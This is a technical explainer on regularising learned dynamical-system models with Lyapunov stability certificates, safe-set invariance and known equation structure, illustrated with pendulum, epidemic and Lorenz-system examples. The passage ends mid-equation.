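# Using a Lyapunov stability certificate to regularise dynamics models learned from few noisy trajectories

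## The problem: a model that fits the recordings and is wrong elsewhere

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of changing systems from measurements. An engineer records how a robot arm or an aircraft moves, picks a family of equations, and looks for the member that best reproduces the recordings. When the recordings are few, short and noisy, many models fit them about equally well, and most of those models are wrong about situations the recordings don't cover. One remedy is to use something the engineer knows apart from the data, for instance that the system always returns to rest from a certain range of starting positions. A Lyapunov stability certificate expresses this knowledge as an inequality, and a learning method can then penalise or exclude models that violate it.

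Good planning often cannot prevent a shortage of data. *Learning Dynamical Systems with Side Information* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2020) gives the example of an airplane whose engine has just failed. The pilot or autopilot has little time to learn how the damaged plane flies before having to land it. Early in an epidemic, there are also few observations of how the disease spreads. The difficulty remains even with more data. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) still lists large long-term prediction errors and the choice of a rich enough class of stable models among the open problems of nonlinear identification.

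### States, vector fields and recordings

The state of a system, x, is a list of numbers that suffices to determine what happens next. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity, since the angle alone does not determine which way it is swinging. The state changes according to a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the state's rate of change. The function f, called the vector field or the dynamics, assigns an arrow to every state, and a trajectory is the path the state traces by following the arrows from a starting point. The equation has no separate input for control commands, so the system is either uncontrolled or includes its controller. Engineers call the real system the plant to distinguish it from the learned model, whose vector field is f̂.

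The engineer has only a handful of sampled trajectories. In *Learning Dynamical Systems Using Local Stability Priors*, Mehrjou, Iannelli and Schölkopf assume, as is usual in practice, that the sensors measure the state but not its velocity, and that each reading carries an independent Gaussian error. The obvious way to estimate a velocity is to subtract two successive readings and divide by the time between them, but the division magnifies the error. Their simulations use noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. At one reading every hundredth of a second, the velocity estimates would have an error of about 7, far larger than a true velocity of 1. So they first fit a smooth curve through each noisy trajectory, differentiate the curve, and only then fit f̂ to the pairs of states and velocities. This two-step procedure is called gradient matching.

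### Overfitting, and the ordinary cure

After smoothing, the problem looks like plain regression. Given states xᵢ and estimated velocities yᵢ, the method chooses a vector field f̂ that makes the sum of ‖f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² small. It chooses from a set called its hypothesis space, such as all polynomials up to some degree or all vector fields that a neural network of a given size can represent. If this space is large and the data are few, f̂ may overfit by reproducing the noise in the recordings or by behaving arbitrarily between and beyond them.

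A regulariser is anything added to the fitting problem to favour some candidates over others on grounds other than fit. The standard example is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² + μ‖θ‖²,

where θ is the list of the model's parameters and μ is a positive weight. The second term pulls the parameters towards zero. A larger μ makes the estimate less sensitive to the accidents of one noisy sample (lower variance) at the price of a systematic error (higher bias). With few data the trade is frequently a good one. But the penalty concerns the size of the parameters, and a vector field with small parameters can still send the state to the wrong place.

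This happens in robotics even with simple motions. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, used several standard regression methods to fit three demonstrations of a movement in the plane. With Gaussian mixture regression, trajectories near the demonstrations stopped at a false target beside the true one, and those elsewhere went to other false targets or diverged. With Gaussian process regression, trajectories reached the target only if they started in a narrow strip around the demonstrations. With locally weighted projection regression, the learned velocity was zero over whole regions, so trajectories starting there stayed where they were. Sindhwani, Tu and Khansari (2018), in *Learning Contracting Vector Fields For Stable Imitation Learning*, fitted an ordinary regression model to seven handwritten copies of the letter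 S. The model followed the letter, but trajectories from slightly different starting points left the desired path.

### One recording, many systems

It is tempting to blame noise for all this. Ahmadi and El Khadir have an example in which there is none. Take the vector field

f(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, x₁).

Its trajectories are circles around the origin, and the one that starts at (1, 0) is (cos t, sin t), the unit circle. Now pick any function g from the plane to itself and form

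h(x) = f(x) + (x₁² + x₂² − 1) g(x).

The bracket is zero on the unit circle, so h equals f there for any g. Both fields therefore perfectly fit a recording that starts at (1, 0), however long it is.

Off the circle, the system's behaviour depends on g. With g(x) = x, the extra term points along the radius, and the distance r from the origin obeys ṙ = r(r² − 1). Outside the circle this rate is positive and grows with r. Ahmadi and El Khadir plot the trajectory from (1.01, 0), which diverges. Solving the equation shows that it reaches infinity at about t = 1.96, before the original system has completed a third of a lap. Inside the circle the rate is negative, and the state spirals in to the origin. With g(x) = −x the signs flip, and every trajectory except the one that starts at the origin converges to the unit circle.

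Ridge regression breaks the tie, but it selects the wrong field. If the hypothesis space consists of polynomial fields of degree three or less, the penalty is the sum of squared coefficients, and μ is vanishingly small, the selected field is f(x) multiplied by (2 + r²)/3. In each component, it replaces one coefficient of size 1 with coefficients of size 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, whose squares have a smaller sum. Its trajectories follow the correct circles, but at the wrong speed everywhere except on the recorded circle. At r = 2, they move at twice the true speed.

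To address this, Ahmadi and El Khadir propose using side information, their term for any knowledge of f besides the trajectories. Their method looks for the best fit only among fields that agree with that knowledge. Stability is one kind of side information, and using it requires a way to test whether a candidate field is stable without simulating it from every possible starting point.

### The pendulum and its energy

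Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, introduces Lyapunov's method with a damped pendulum. Its equation is

ml²θ̈ + mgl sin θ = −bθ̇,

with θ the angle from hanging straight down, m the mass, l the length, g the acceleration of gravity and b > 0 the damping. The pendulum has two kinds of equilibrium, that is, states at which it stays at rest because f(x) = 0. It can hang straight down, or it can balance exactly upright. Only the hanging position recovers from a small push. The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to it.

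Nobody can write down the pendulum's motion in elementary formulas, yet it is plain that friction will eventually bring it to rest. Energy makes the argument exact. Measured so that it is zero when the pendulum hangs still, the energy is

V = ½ml²θ̇² + mgl(1 − cos θ).

Differentiating V and putting in the equation of motion leaves dV/dt = −bθ̇², which is never positive. V can only fall or stand still.

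A Lyapunov function generalises this. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive around it, and falls along every trajectory in some region, whether or not it has anything to do with physical energy. By the chain rule, the rate at which V changes along a trajectory is ∇V(x)·f(x), the slope of V in the direction in which the state is moving. The decrease condition comes in a weaker and a stronger form:

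∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 away from the equilibrium, or
∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −αV(x).

The number α > 0 is the decay rate. Under the stronger form, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), so with α = 0.7 per second it falls by about half or more each second.

The condition is useful for learning because it involves f only through its value at x. We can therefore test a candidate f̂ at any state, including states far from every recording, and the test takes one dot product instead of a simulation.

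The pendulum's energy does not quite meet the strict decrease condition, because it stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing, when the velocity is zero. Tedrake handles this with LaSalle's theorem: if V never rises and trajectories stay bounded, the state converges to the largest invariant set (one that no trajectory leaves once inside) on which V has stopped falling. A pendulum at the end of a swing starts moving again at once, so that set contains only the equilibria. Alternatively, adding a small enough multiple of θ̇ sin θ to the energy gives a V that falls strictly at every state with |θ| < π except hanging rest. A learning method that checks the decrease condition state by state needs a function like this, because with the plain energy even the true pendulum would fail the strict test at the end of every swing.

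### From a decreasing function to a region of attraction

A sublevel set of V is the set of states at which V is at most some value c. For the pendulum, it is all states with no more than a given amount of energy. If a sublevel set is bounded, and V falls at every state in it except the equilibrium, then the whole set lies inside the region of attraction. Both Tedrake and Mehrjou and colleagues state this theorem in nearly the same form, and the rest depends on it. A trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c. Since V keeps falling everywhere except at the equilibrium and can never go below zero, the trajectory can only end up at the equilibrium.

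The word "bounded" is needed because otherwise the state could go to infinity while V kept decreasing. The region where V decreases also can't be assumed to be the region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave it even though V decreases all the way to its edge, and nothing is guaranteed after that. Convergence is guaranteed only from a sublevel set of V that lies entirely inside the region.

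A pendulum balanced upright has energy 2mgl. For any c below 2mgl, the states around the hanging position with energy at most c form a bounded set from which the pendulum cannot go over the top. This set lies in the region of attraction, by an argument that uses LaSalle's theorem to cover the ends of the swings. The true region is larger, because a pendulum that starts with slightly too much energy may lose the surplus to friction before it reaches the top. The sublevel set is therefore a conservative inner estimate.

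The estimate is sometimes exact, as in Tedrake's example ẋ = −x + x³ with V = ½x². Here dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, which is negative precisely when 0 < |x| < 1, and the origin's region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1. The radius in the circle example with g(x) = x follows the same equation, so we can use ½(x₁² + x₂²) in the same way to show that the inside of the unit circle is that system's region of attraction.

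A certificate is a function together with a region on which it satisfies conditions that imply stability or safety. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) describe a "safety certificate" for states from which a robot can always recover to a known rest point. Barrier functions are certificates that guarantee only that the state stays out of a forbidden region, not that it converges.

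In the unit circle example, suppose the engineer knows that the plant never leaves the disc of radius 2 once inside it. This excludes the field with g(x) = x, which points outwards at the edge of the disc, with ṙ = 6. The ridge solution is still allowed because it runs along the edge without crossing it, but its speed there is wrong by a factor of two. A certificate constrains the field's direction relative to V but does not constrain motion along the level curves of V, which only data or some other prior can determine.

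### Where the idea came from

Robotics researchers developed methods for learning models with a built-in guarantee of stability, because a robot arm should copy a few demonstrations and still reach its target after a knock. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard constrained a mixture of Gaussians in 2011 so that every trajectory ends at the target. In 2018 Sindhwani and colleagues instead required contraction, a condition under which neighbouring trajectories approach one another. Singh, Sindhwani and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Stabilizable Dynamical Systems via Control Contraction Metrics*, extended the idea to systems with control inputs and called it a control-theoretic regulariser. Singh, Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization*, then applied it to a real quadrotor. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics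 Models*, trained a neural network for the dynamics jointly with one for the Lyapunov function, so that the model is stable everywhere even before training. But many plants are stable only from some starting states, and two works of 2020 used knowledge of those states as their prior. Khosravi and Smith (2020), in *Nonlinear System Identification with Prior Knowledge of the Region of Attraction*, assumed that the engineer already knows part of the region of attraction. Mehrjou and colleagues, whose journal version followed in 2023, estimated the region from experiments and used the resulting Lyapunov function "as a regularization term" in the fitting loss. More recently, *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* (2026) searches for readable equations and a Lyapunov function together, and *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and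 Their Regions of Attraction* (2026) returns to neural networks that are stable only locally.

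## Choosing the prior: known stability, a known safe set or a known form of the equations

An engineer with few recordings may know that the plant returns to rest, that it never leaves some safe set, or that its equations have a certain form. Each kind of knowledge excludes different vector fields from the hypothesis space, so different things remain to be learned from the data.

### A half-space at every state

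If V and the decay rate α are fixed, we can compute V(x) and ∇V(x) at any state x, so the velocity v = f(x) is the only unknown in the decrease condition ∇V(x)·v ≤ −αV(x). This inequality is linear in v, so the permitted velocities form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Manek and Kolter use this geometry to build networks that shift every velocity into the permitted half-space.

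The boundary is perpendicular to ∇V(x), so the certificate's inequality limits only the velocity component along ∇V(x) and leaves motion along the level sets free. The state must descend V at a speed of at least αV(x)/‖∇V(x)‖, but may descend faster. For a plant with six state variables, the other five velocity components remain free.

For example, if V = ‖x‖² and α = 1, then at x = (1, 0) the value of V is 1 and ∇V is (2, 0). The condition becomes 2v₁ ≤ −1, or v₁ ≤ −0.5, and v₂ is unconstrained. The level sets of V are circles, so a model may orbit the equilibrium in either direction and at any speed, as long as it also moves inwards fast enough.

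A half-space is convex, which means that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If two vector fields satisfy the decrease condition for the same V, their average therefore satisfies it too. This fails when the engineer knows only that the plant is stable and has no V. Consider the systems

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ and
ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = 10x₁ − x₂.

Stable systems do not form a convex set. For example, the systems ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ and ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = 10x₁ − x₂ both converge to the origin from everywhere, but their average is ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 5x₂, ẋ₂ = 5x₁ − x₂, and a state with x₁ = x₂ grows as e^(4t). Manek and Kolter point out that even for linear systems, learning the dynamics and a quadratic Lyapunov function V together is not a convex problem. Ahmadi and El Khadir leave stability off their list of six convenient kinds of side information for the same reason. Knowing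 only that a system is stable is therefore much harder to use than knowing a particular V.

### A condition on the boundary only

Safe-set knowledge concerns an invariant set B. Suppose that B consists of the states at which some differentiable functions h₁, …, hₘ are all at least zero. If no trajectory leaves B, then

∇hⱼ(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every x in B where hⱼ(x) = 0.

For trajectories to stay in the set, the velocity at its edge must not point outwards. Nagumo's theorem, as Ahmadi and El Khadir state it, gives the converse if B is convex, the hⱼ are continuously differentiable, and at every boundary point the gradients of those hⱼ that equal zero there are linearly independent. An earlier draft of their paper claimed the equivalence incorrectly. The converse can fail without the condition on the gradients. For example, h(x) = −x³ describes the half-line x ≤ 0, and its gradient is zero at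 the boundary point. The product of the gradient and the velocity is then zero for every field, so every field passes the test, including ẋ = 1, which carries the state out of the set.

To compare this with a stability certificate, let B be the sublevel set V ≤ c, so that h = c − V. Nagumo's condition then requires ∇V·f ≤ 0 only where V = c, whereas the decrease condition applies throughout the interior. Any field that satisfies the decrease condition on the sublevel set also keeps it invariant, but many fields keep it invariant without being stable. In the circle example with g(x) = −x, the state moves inwards at the edge of the disc of radius 2 but moves away from the origin when it starts near it.

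How much a condition on the boundary affects the interior depends on the hypothesis space. A large neural network can satisfy the condition by pointing the vector field inwards in a thin layer along the edge, with no improvement elsewhere, whereas a less flexible model must also change in the interior. For example, suppose there is a single state variable on the interval from −1 to 1 and the model is the linear field f̂(x) = p + qx. Invariance requires p − q ≥ 0 at the left end and p + q ≤ 0 at the right end, hence q ≤ −|p|. Unless the field is zero everywhere, q is negative and the model has one stable equilibrium, inside the interval. In this small hypothesis space, knowing the safe set amounts to knowing that the plant is stable. This is no longer true for cubic fields. The field ẋ = x/4 − x³ keeps the interval invariant, but its equilibrium at zero is unstable.

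### Why a correct restriction cannot hurt

Suppose that the true velocity at x = (1, 0) is (−1, 1) and that a fit to noisy data gives (0.5, 1). The estimate points away from the equilibrium and violates v₁ ≤ −0.5. We can project it, that is, replace it with the nearest velocity in the half-space, by subtracting

[(∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²] ∇V(x).

The numerator measures the violation, here 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. Dividing by ‖∇V‖² = 4 and multiplying by ∇V = (2, 0) gives a correction of (1, 0). The projected estimate is (−0.5, 1), and the error falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

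This improvement is no accident of the numbers. Let K be any closed convex set that contains the true velocity f, let f̂ be an estimate outside K, and let P be the point of K nearest to f̂. The segment from P to f lies in K, and none of its points is closer to f̂ than P is. The lines from P to f̂ and from P to f must therefore meet at a right angle or a wider one, which gives

‖f̂ − f‖² ≥ ‖f̂ − P‖² + ‖P − f‖².

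Projection reduces the squared error by at least the square of the distance it moves the estimate. In the example, 2.25 is more than 1 + 0.25. An estimate already in K stays where it is, so projection never increases the error. The argument applies at each state separately, so the result holds for the whole field.

Projection does not correct errors along the boundary. If the estimate had been (0.5, 3), projection would have moved it to (−0.5, 3), reducing the error only from 2.5 to about 2.06. It also does not help with an estimate such as (−3, 1), which is wrong by 2 but descends V and so passes the test.

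Statisticians use the same reasoning for curves of known shape, such as children's height, which rises with age. *Shape-Enforcing Operators for Generic Point and Interval Estimators of Functions* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) studies corrections that turn any estimated curve into one with the required shape. If a correction does not change curves that already have that shape and never increases the distance between two curves, the corrected estimate is at least as close to the truth as the original.

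The guarantee holds only for the distance used in the projection. This matters because learning methods usually impose the restriction during the fit rather than afterwards. If a model is linear in its coefficients and can represent the truth, a constrained least-squares fit is also a projection, but it measures distance only at the recorded states. The constraint therefore can't increase the total squared error at those states, but it can increase the error elsewhere. Ahmadi and El Khadir compared fits with and without correct side information in 54 cases, and the side information reduced the average error over a grid of states in 49 of them. Two of the five exceptions come from fitting a polynomial of degree 4 to one 20-sample trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three state variables. Such a polynomial has 35 coefficients per component, more than the data can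 determine. In one of these two cases the side information raised the error from 858 to 6,220, though the model was useless even without it.

### Knowing the form of the equations

A structural prior restricts the field at every state. The simplest one fixes the field's polynomial degree, which leaves only its coefficients unknown. In the plane, a polynomial field has 30 coefficients at degree 4, 20 at degree 3 and 12 at degree 2.

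Often the engineer expects the equations to contain only a few terms but doesn't know which ones. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz published in 2016, starts from a library of candidate terms, such as all monomials up to degree 5. It fits all their coefficients by least squares, deletes every term whose coefficient is below a threshold in magnitude, refits the rest, and repeats until no coefficient is below the threshold. *Constrained Sparse Galerkin Regression* (2016), by Loiseau and Brunton, adds constraints that make the model conserve energy.

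The initial fit is the weak point when data are scarce. Machado and Jones (2023), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Side Information (SINDy-SI)*, note that if the library has more terms than there are samples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and thresholding may delete terms that the true equations contain. The projection argument does not apply here, because sparse models do not form a convex set. For example, ẋ = x² and ẋ = x³ have one term each, but their average has two. Suppose the true coefficients of two terms are (1, 0) and the estimate is (0.5, 0.6). The nearest one-term model is (0, 0.6), which keeps the wrong term and raises the error from 0.78 to 1.17, even though the true model has only one term.

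Physics can also supply the form of the equations. In a Hamiltonian system, such as a pendulum without friction, one energy function H determines how all the variables change, and H itself stays constant. Ahmadi and El Khadir fitted such a pendulum from ten noisy samples on two trajectories. The angle θ changes at the rate θ̇ by definition, so they only had to learn the acceleration, which they modelled as a polynomial of degree 5 in θ and θ̇, with 21 coefficients. The pendulum's left-right symmetry reduces these to 12. Requiring the field to be Hamiltonian as well rules out any dependence on θ̇ and leaves three, the coefficients of θ, θ³ and θ⁵. They also required the acceleration to point towards the hanging position, an inequality that does not change the number of coefficients. The unrestricted fit could not reproduce even the recorded trajectories, whereas the fit with all the restrictions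 was almost identical to the true field.

An engineer often knows part of the equations and wants to learn the rest. The model is then f̂ = f₀ + q, where f₀ is the known physics and q is a learned residual. A certificate applies directly to the residual, since the condition ∇V·q ≤ −αV − ∇V·f₀ still restricts q to a half-space at each state, with the boundary shifted by the known term ∇V·f₀. For a pendulum with known gravity and unknown friction, ml²θ̈ + mgl sin θ = q(θ, θ̇), and the energy changes at the rate θ̇q. If the energy must never rise, q must oppose the motion or be zero, which is roughly what one would expect of friction.

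### Which forms imply stability

A polynomial degree or a short list of terms does not determine whether a system is stable. For example, ẋ = −x and ẋ = x are both linear with one term, but only the first is stable. Combining known physics with a residual does not guarantee stability either, even if the physics alone is stable, because the residual can make the combined model unstable.

In a gradient system, f = −∇U for some potential U, so U falls at the rate ‖∇U‖². This excludes sustained oscillation, but trajectories converge only if U has a suitable minimum. For example, U = −½x² gives ẋ = x, which diverges. The form also excludes many stable plants, including those that spiral into an equilibrium, such as a lightly damped pendulum.

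A model in Hamiltonian form cannot satisfy a certificate of convergence. Trajectories that start near a strict minimum of the Hamiltonian H stay near it but do not converge to it, so the equilibrium has no region of attraction beyond itself. If an engineer is sure that a plant conserves energy, a strict decrease condition is the wrong prior for it.

Port-Hamiltonian form adds losses:

ẋ = (J(x) − R(x))∇H(x),

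where J is an antisymmetric matrix, which moves energy around inside the system, and R is a symmetric positive semidefinite one, which removes it. Without inputs, H changes at the rate −∇H·R∇H, which is never positive. The damped pendulum has this form, with friction as the only non-zero entry of R. If H has a strict minimum, that equilibrium is stable, and if R is positive definite, nearby trajectories converge to it. With friction in only some directions, one needs LaSalle's theorem to prove convergence, as for the pendulum.

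This looks like a stronger prior than a Lyapunov function, but that depends on how freely J and R may vary. For any field with ∇V·f ≤ 0, let u be the part of f perpendicular to ∇V. At every state where ∇V is not zero, set

R = −(∇V·f / ‖∇V‖²) I and J = (u∇Vᵀ − ∇Vuᵀ) / ‖∇V‖².

Multiplying out (J − R)∇H gives back f, so with H fixed and J and R unrestricted, port-Hamiltonian form is equivalent to the inequality ∇H·f ≤ 0. It narrows the choice of f further only when the engineer also knows something about J and R, for instance that they are constant or that friction acts only in certain directions.

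### Fewer unknowns or a smaller set

An equality constraint such as the Hamiltonian condition removes whole directions from the hypothesis space, so the data no longer have to determine the model in those directions. An inequality constraint excludes part of the space without reducing its dimension.

Suppose repeated experiments at x = (1, 0) give estimates of v₁ that are normally distributed around the true value of −1, and we move every estimate above −0.5 down to −0.5. If the standard deviation is 1, this happens in 31% of experiments, and the mean squared error of v₁ falls by 41%. If it is 0.25, this happens in 2% of experiments, and the error falls by 4%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the correction almost never happens. The inequality corrects errors in only one direction, so the reduction cannot exceed one half however large the noise, whereas an equation that fixed v₁ would remove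 the error entirely.

Research on monotone regression, which fits curves known to be increasing, supports this. Chetverikov and Wilhelm (2015), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimation Under Monotonicity*, explain that if the true curve is strictly increasing, a large enough sample yields an increasing estimate without any constraint, so the constrained and unconstrained estimates coincide. The constraint helps when the sample is small, or when the true curve is nearly flat and so close to violating the constraint. *Estimation and inference of domain means subject to shape constraints* (2018) has a related result for population groups whose averages have a known order. The constraint can bias the estimates, but in the large-sample theory the bias vanishes if the true averages satisfy the ordering strictly.

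A shape constraint alone is also a weak substitute for other knowledge. Chen and colleagues note that the error of an estimate that uses only monotonicity falls as n^(−1/3) for n samples, while methods that exploit smoothness do better. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as many samples with monotonicity alone, compared with a hundred times as many for a correct model with a fixed number of coefficients, whose error falls as n^(−1/2).

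There are two reasons to expect a stability certificate to help more than the one-state calculation suggests. First, a polynomial has the same coefficients everywhere, so an extreme coefficient that the data fail to exclude is likely to violate an inequality at some state, and the inequalities at many states together can bound it above and below. Second, Chetverikov and Wilhelm found that imposing monotonicity helped a great deal in a problem where estimation amplifies noise, even when the true curve was well away from flat. Estimating velocities from noisy positions also amplifies noise, so the benefit may last longer here than in ordinary regression, though their theorem does not cover this case.

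If a continuous model f̂ satisfies the decrease condition all around the supposed equilibrium at the origin, then f̂(0) must be zero. Otherwise the model's trajectory from the origin would move away, and V would rise from zero to a positive value. This constraint removes one unknown per state variable. A fit that ignores it will violate the inequality near the origin, however much data it has, because the permitted margin shrinks to zero there. It is simpler to impose f̂(0) = 0 from the start.

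### Twenty measurements of an epidemic

Ahmadi and El Khadir give an example in which form and safe-set knowledge act both separately and together. A sexually transmitted disease spreads between men and women, and x₁ and x₂ are the infected fractions of each. The true equations are

ẋ₁ = −0.05x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₁)x₂,
ẋ₂ = −0.05x₂ + 0.1(1 − x₂)x₁,

where the negative terms describe recovery and the positive ones infection. The data are 20 samples, one per unit of time, from a single trajectory that starts at (0.7, 0.3). The states are exact, and the velocities carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

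They first fitted a polynomial of degree 3 by least squares, treating the true degree of 2 as unknown. The fit reproduced the recorded trajectory but was badly wrong over the rest of the unit square. They then added three pieces of knowledge in turn. First, there are no new infections without infected people, so the vector field is zero at the origin, which fixes 2 of the 20 coefficients. Second, the infected fractions stay between 0 and 1, so the unit square is invariant, and by Nagumo's condition the field must not point outwards on any of its four edges. Third, women are infected faster when more men are infected, and vice versa, so ∂ẋ₂/∂x₁ ≥ 0 and ∂ẋ₁/∂x₂ ≥ 0 throughout the square. They used sum-of-squares methods to turn the inequalities into conditions that a solver can handle.

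Each addition fixed a fault in the previous model. The plain fit had no equilibrium at the origin. The fit with the equilibrium still sent trajectories out of the box, and the fit with both still had infection rates that fell when they should have risen. With all three, the field resembled the true one across the whole square. For polynomials of degree 2, the equilibrium alone brought the model quite close to the true field, and all three made it almost indistinguishable to the eye. The coefficients were less accurate. In the equation for men, the recovery term was −0.084 instead of −0.05, and an extra term, 0.038x₁², which is not in the true equation, compensated for the difference.

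They also used the degree-3 models to choose how much of the population to test for the disease, and applied each choice to the true system. The policy had to balance the cost of testing against infections after 20 units of time, starting from 50% of men and 40% of women infected. The policy from the model without side information left 45% of men and 40% of women infected. Adding the equilibrium reduced these figures to 41% and 29%, adding the invariant box reduced them to 31% and 12%, and adding monotonicity reduced both to 1%. The equilibrium condition, which is an equation, helped least here, and monotonicity helped most, although it is only an inequality.

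Further runs varied the degree and the number of trajectories, with random starting points and a noise level of 0.001. The table gives the average velocity error over the unit square, with no side information and with all three pieces of it.

| Degree | One trajectory, without | One trajectory, with | Three trajectories, without | Three trajectories, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 189 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
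| 3 | 229 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 16,300 | 21.7 | 421 | 0.575 |

With one trajectory, knowing the degree is not enough. The samples lie along a single curve, so the error is still 189. Side information without the right degree reduces the error at degree 4 from 16,300 to 21.7, which is still far too large. Only the two together give a usable model. With three trajectories and the correct degree, the data suffice without side information, as the theory of inequalities predicts.

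In that last case, the side information even raised the error, from 0.018 to 0.083. The cause is probably numerical, because the training error also rose, from 0.001 to 0.002. The true field satisfies every constraint and fits the training data to within the noise, so an exact solver should have found a field that fits at least as well.

None of the three pieces of knowledge is a Lyapunov certificate. The disease-free state, at the origin, is unstable in this model, since a small outbreak grows until half of each group is infected. A certificate of stability there would be false, and a certificate at the other equilibrium would require knowing where it is. A model class in which every vector field is globally stable would also exclude the true system, which has two equilibria. Mehrjou and colleagues object in general that such classes suit only systems with a single attractor.

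### Combining the priors

Machado and Jones tested the combination of sparsity and side information on the Lorenz system. Their library contained all 56 monomials up to degree 5. They trained each model on one trajectory of 40 samples and tested it on 99 others. The side information was that the origin is an equilibrium and that each variable's rate of change falls as that variable grows. SINDy-SI imposes these conditions in every round of deleting terms. The table gives the average velocity error.

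| Velocity noise | Least squares | SINDy | Side information only | SINDy-SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56,300 | 3,190,000 | 822 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 559,000 | 1,280,000 | 18,900 | 1,660 |
| 1 | 5,130,000 | 14,900,000 | 216,000 | 115,000 |

SINDy alone did worse than plain least squares at every noise level, which is consistent with it deleting the wrong terms. Once the side information had made the initial fit more reliable, deleting terms reduced the error by a further factor of 400 at the lowest noise level. At the highest noise level, the factor was less than two and all the models were poor. Machado and Jones picked the deletion threshold by hand and used the same one for both sparse methods, so SINDy might have done better with a threshold tuned for it.

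*Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* also uses sparsity, searching for sparse equations and a Lyapunov function V together and requiring V to decrease at the recorded states. On one noisy trajectory of a cubic oscillator, with a noise level of 0.03, this method found the correct terms, while two sparse-regression methods without the Lyapunov conditions chose wrong ones. It checks the conditions only at the recorded states, so the model may not be stable elsewhere.

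A correct form is the most powerful of these priors. It also determines the motion along the level sets of V, and it carries over to states far from the data. However, it requires the most knowledge, and a wrong form causes errors that more data will not remove. A safe set is often the easiest prior to be sure of (for example, fractions lie between 0 and 1 and volumes are never negative), but it constrains the vector field only at the set's boundary and helps little if the model is very flexible. A stability certificate constrains the field throughout a region and needs no equations, so it can be used with a kernel method or a neural network, for which a form is usually unavailable. *Control-Oriented System Identification* gives a practical reason to build in such properties: many controller design methods rely on them for their guarantees.

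All correct convex restrictions can be imposed together, since the intersection of convex sets is convex and still contains the true dynamics. An engineer who knows the degree of the equations, the equilibrium and a safe set has little reason to leave any of them out. The Lyapunov certificate is the hardest to add because its decrease condition is convex only for a fixed Lyapunov function V, and the engineer needs that V before having a model of the plant.

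## Obtaining the certificate before the dynamics are known

A Lyapunov function V can be chosen for a plant whose equations are unknown. The decrease condition contains the unknown dynamics f, but it is an inequality, and one can be sure that an inequality holds without knowing the quantities in it. For example, we know that friction slows a pendulum even if we haven't measured the friction. A single V also fits many plants, namely all those whose velocities point in a direction in which V decreases.

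Giesl, Hamzi and colleagues (2016), in *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data*, recall the converse theorems of stability theory, which state that if f is smooth and the plant approaches its equilibrium exponentially fast, some V decreases on the whole region of attraction. The theorems do not give that V to an engineer, who needs it to write the inequality that constrains the model. The several ways to find a V differ in how much they use knowledge from outside the recordings, which largely determines how much V can add to a fit.

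### Physical energy

In the earlier example of a pendulum with unknown friction, the energy never rises as long as friction opposes the motion, so the same V works whether the friction is proportional to the speed, to its square or to something more complicated. Engineers also reason this way informally. Huang's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Lyapunov Theory*, give "physical intuition" as one of two ways to see that a pendulum with friction is stable when it hangs.

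The argument needs the right ratio k = g/l. Dividing by the inertia gives θ̈ = −k sin θ − q, where q is the friction, and the energy V = ½θ̇² + k(1 − cos θ). If the engineer uses k′ instead of k in V, then V changes at the rate −qθ̇ + (k′ − k)θ̇ sin θ. For a one-metre pendulum with k = 9.81, friction q = 0.5θ̇ and a k′ that is 5% too large, this V rises at θ = 90° for every velocity between 0 and 0.98 radians per second, so the true pendulum violates the certificate there. The strict version of the energy, which adds a small multiple of θ̇ sin θ, tolerates a small enough error in k.

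Designing a feedback controller for a plant often produces a Lyapunov function V as well. Richards and colleagues, for example, balanced a simulated inverted pendulum with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller whose design equations also give a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear model.

### A rough linear model

Close to an equilibrium at the origin, most smooth plants behave almost linearly, ẋ ≈ Ax. An engineer can estimate the matrix A from small pushes around the equilibrium with ordinary linear identification, which needs far fewer data than a nonlinear model. Barreau and Bastianello (2024), in *(Un)supervised Learning of Maximal Lyapunov Functions*, note that if all eigenvalues of A have strictly negative real parts, the plant has a quadratic Lyapunov function near the equilibrium. To find it, one solves the Lyapunov equation

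AᵀQ + QA = −I

for a symmetric matrix Q and sets V(x) = xᵀQx. The linear part of the dynamics then makes V change at exactly −‖x‖². The method fails in borderline cases such as ẋ = −x³, which is stable although its linear part is zero.

The usual test case is the Van der Pol oscillator, a model of a self-sustaining electrical oscillation. Run forwards, it settles onto a closed loop. Run backwards in time, the loop repels trajectories and everything inside it converges to the origin, so the region of attraction is exactly the inside of the loop. The reversed equations are

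ẋ = −y,
ẏ = x + (x² − 1)y,

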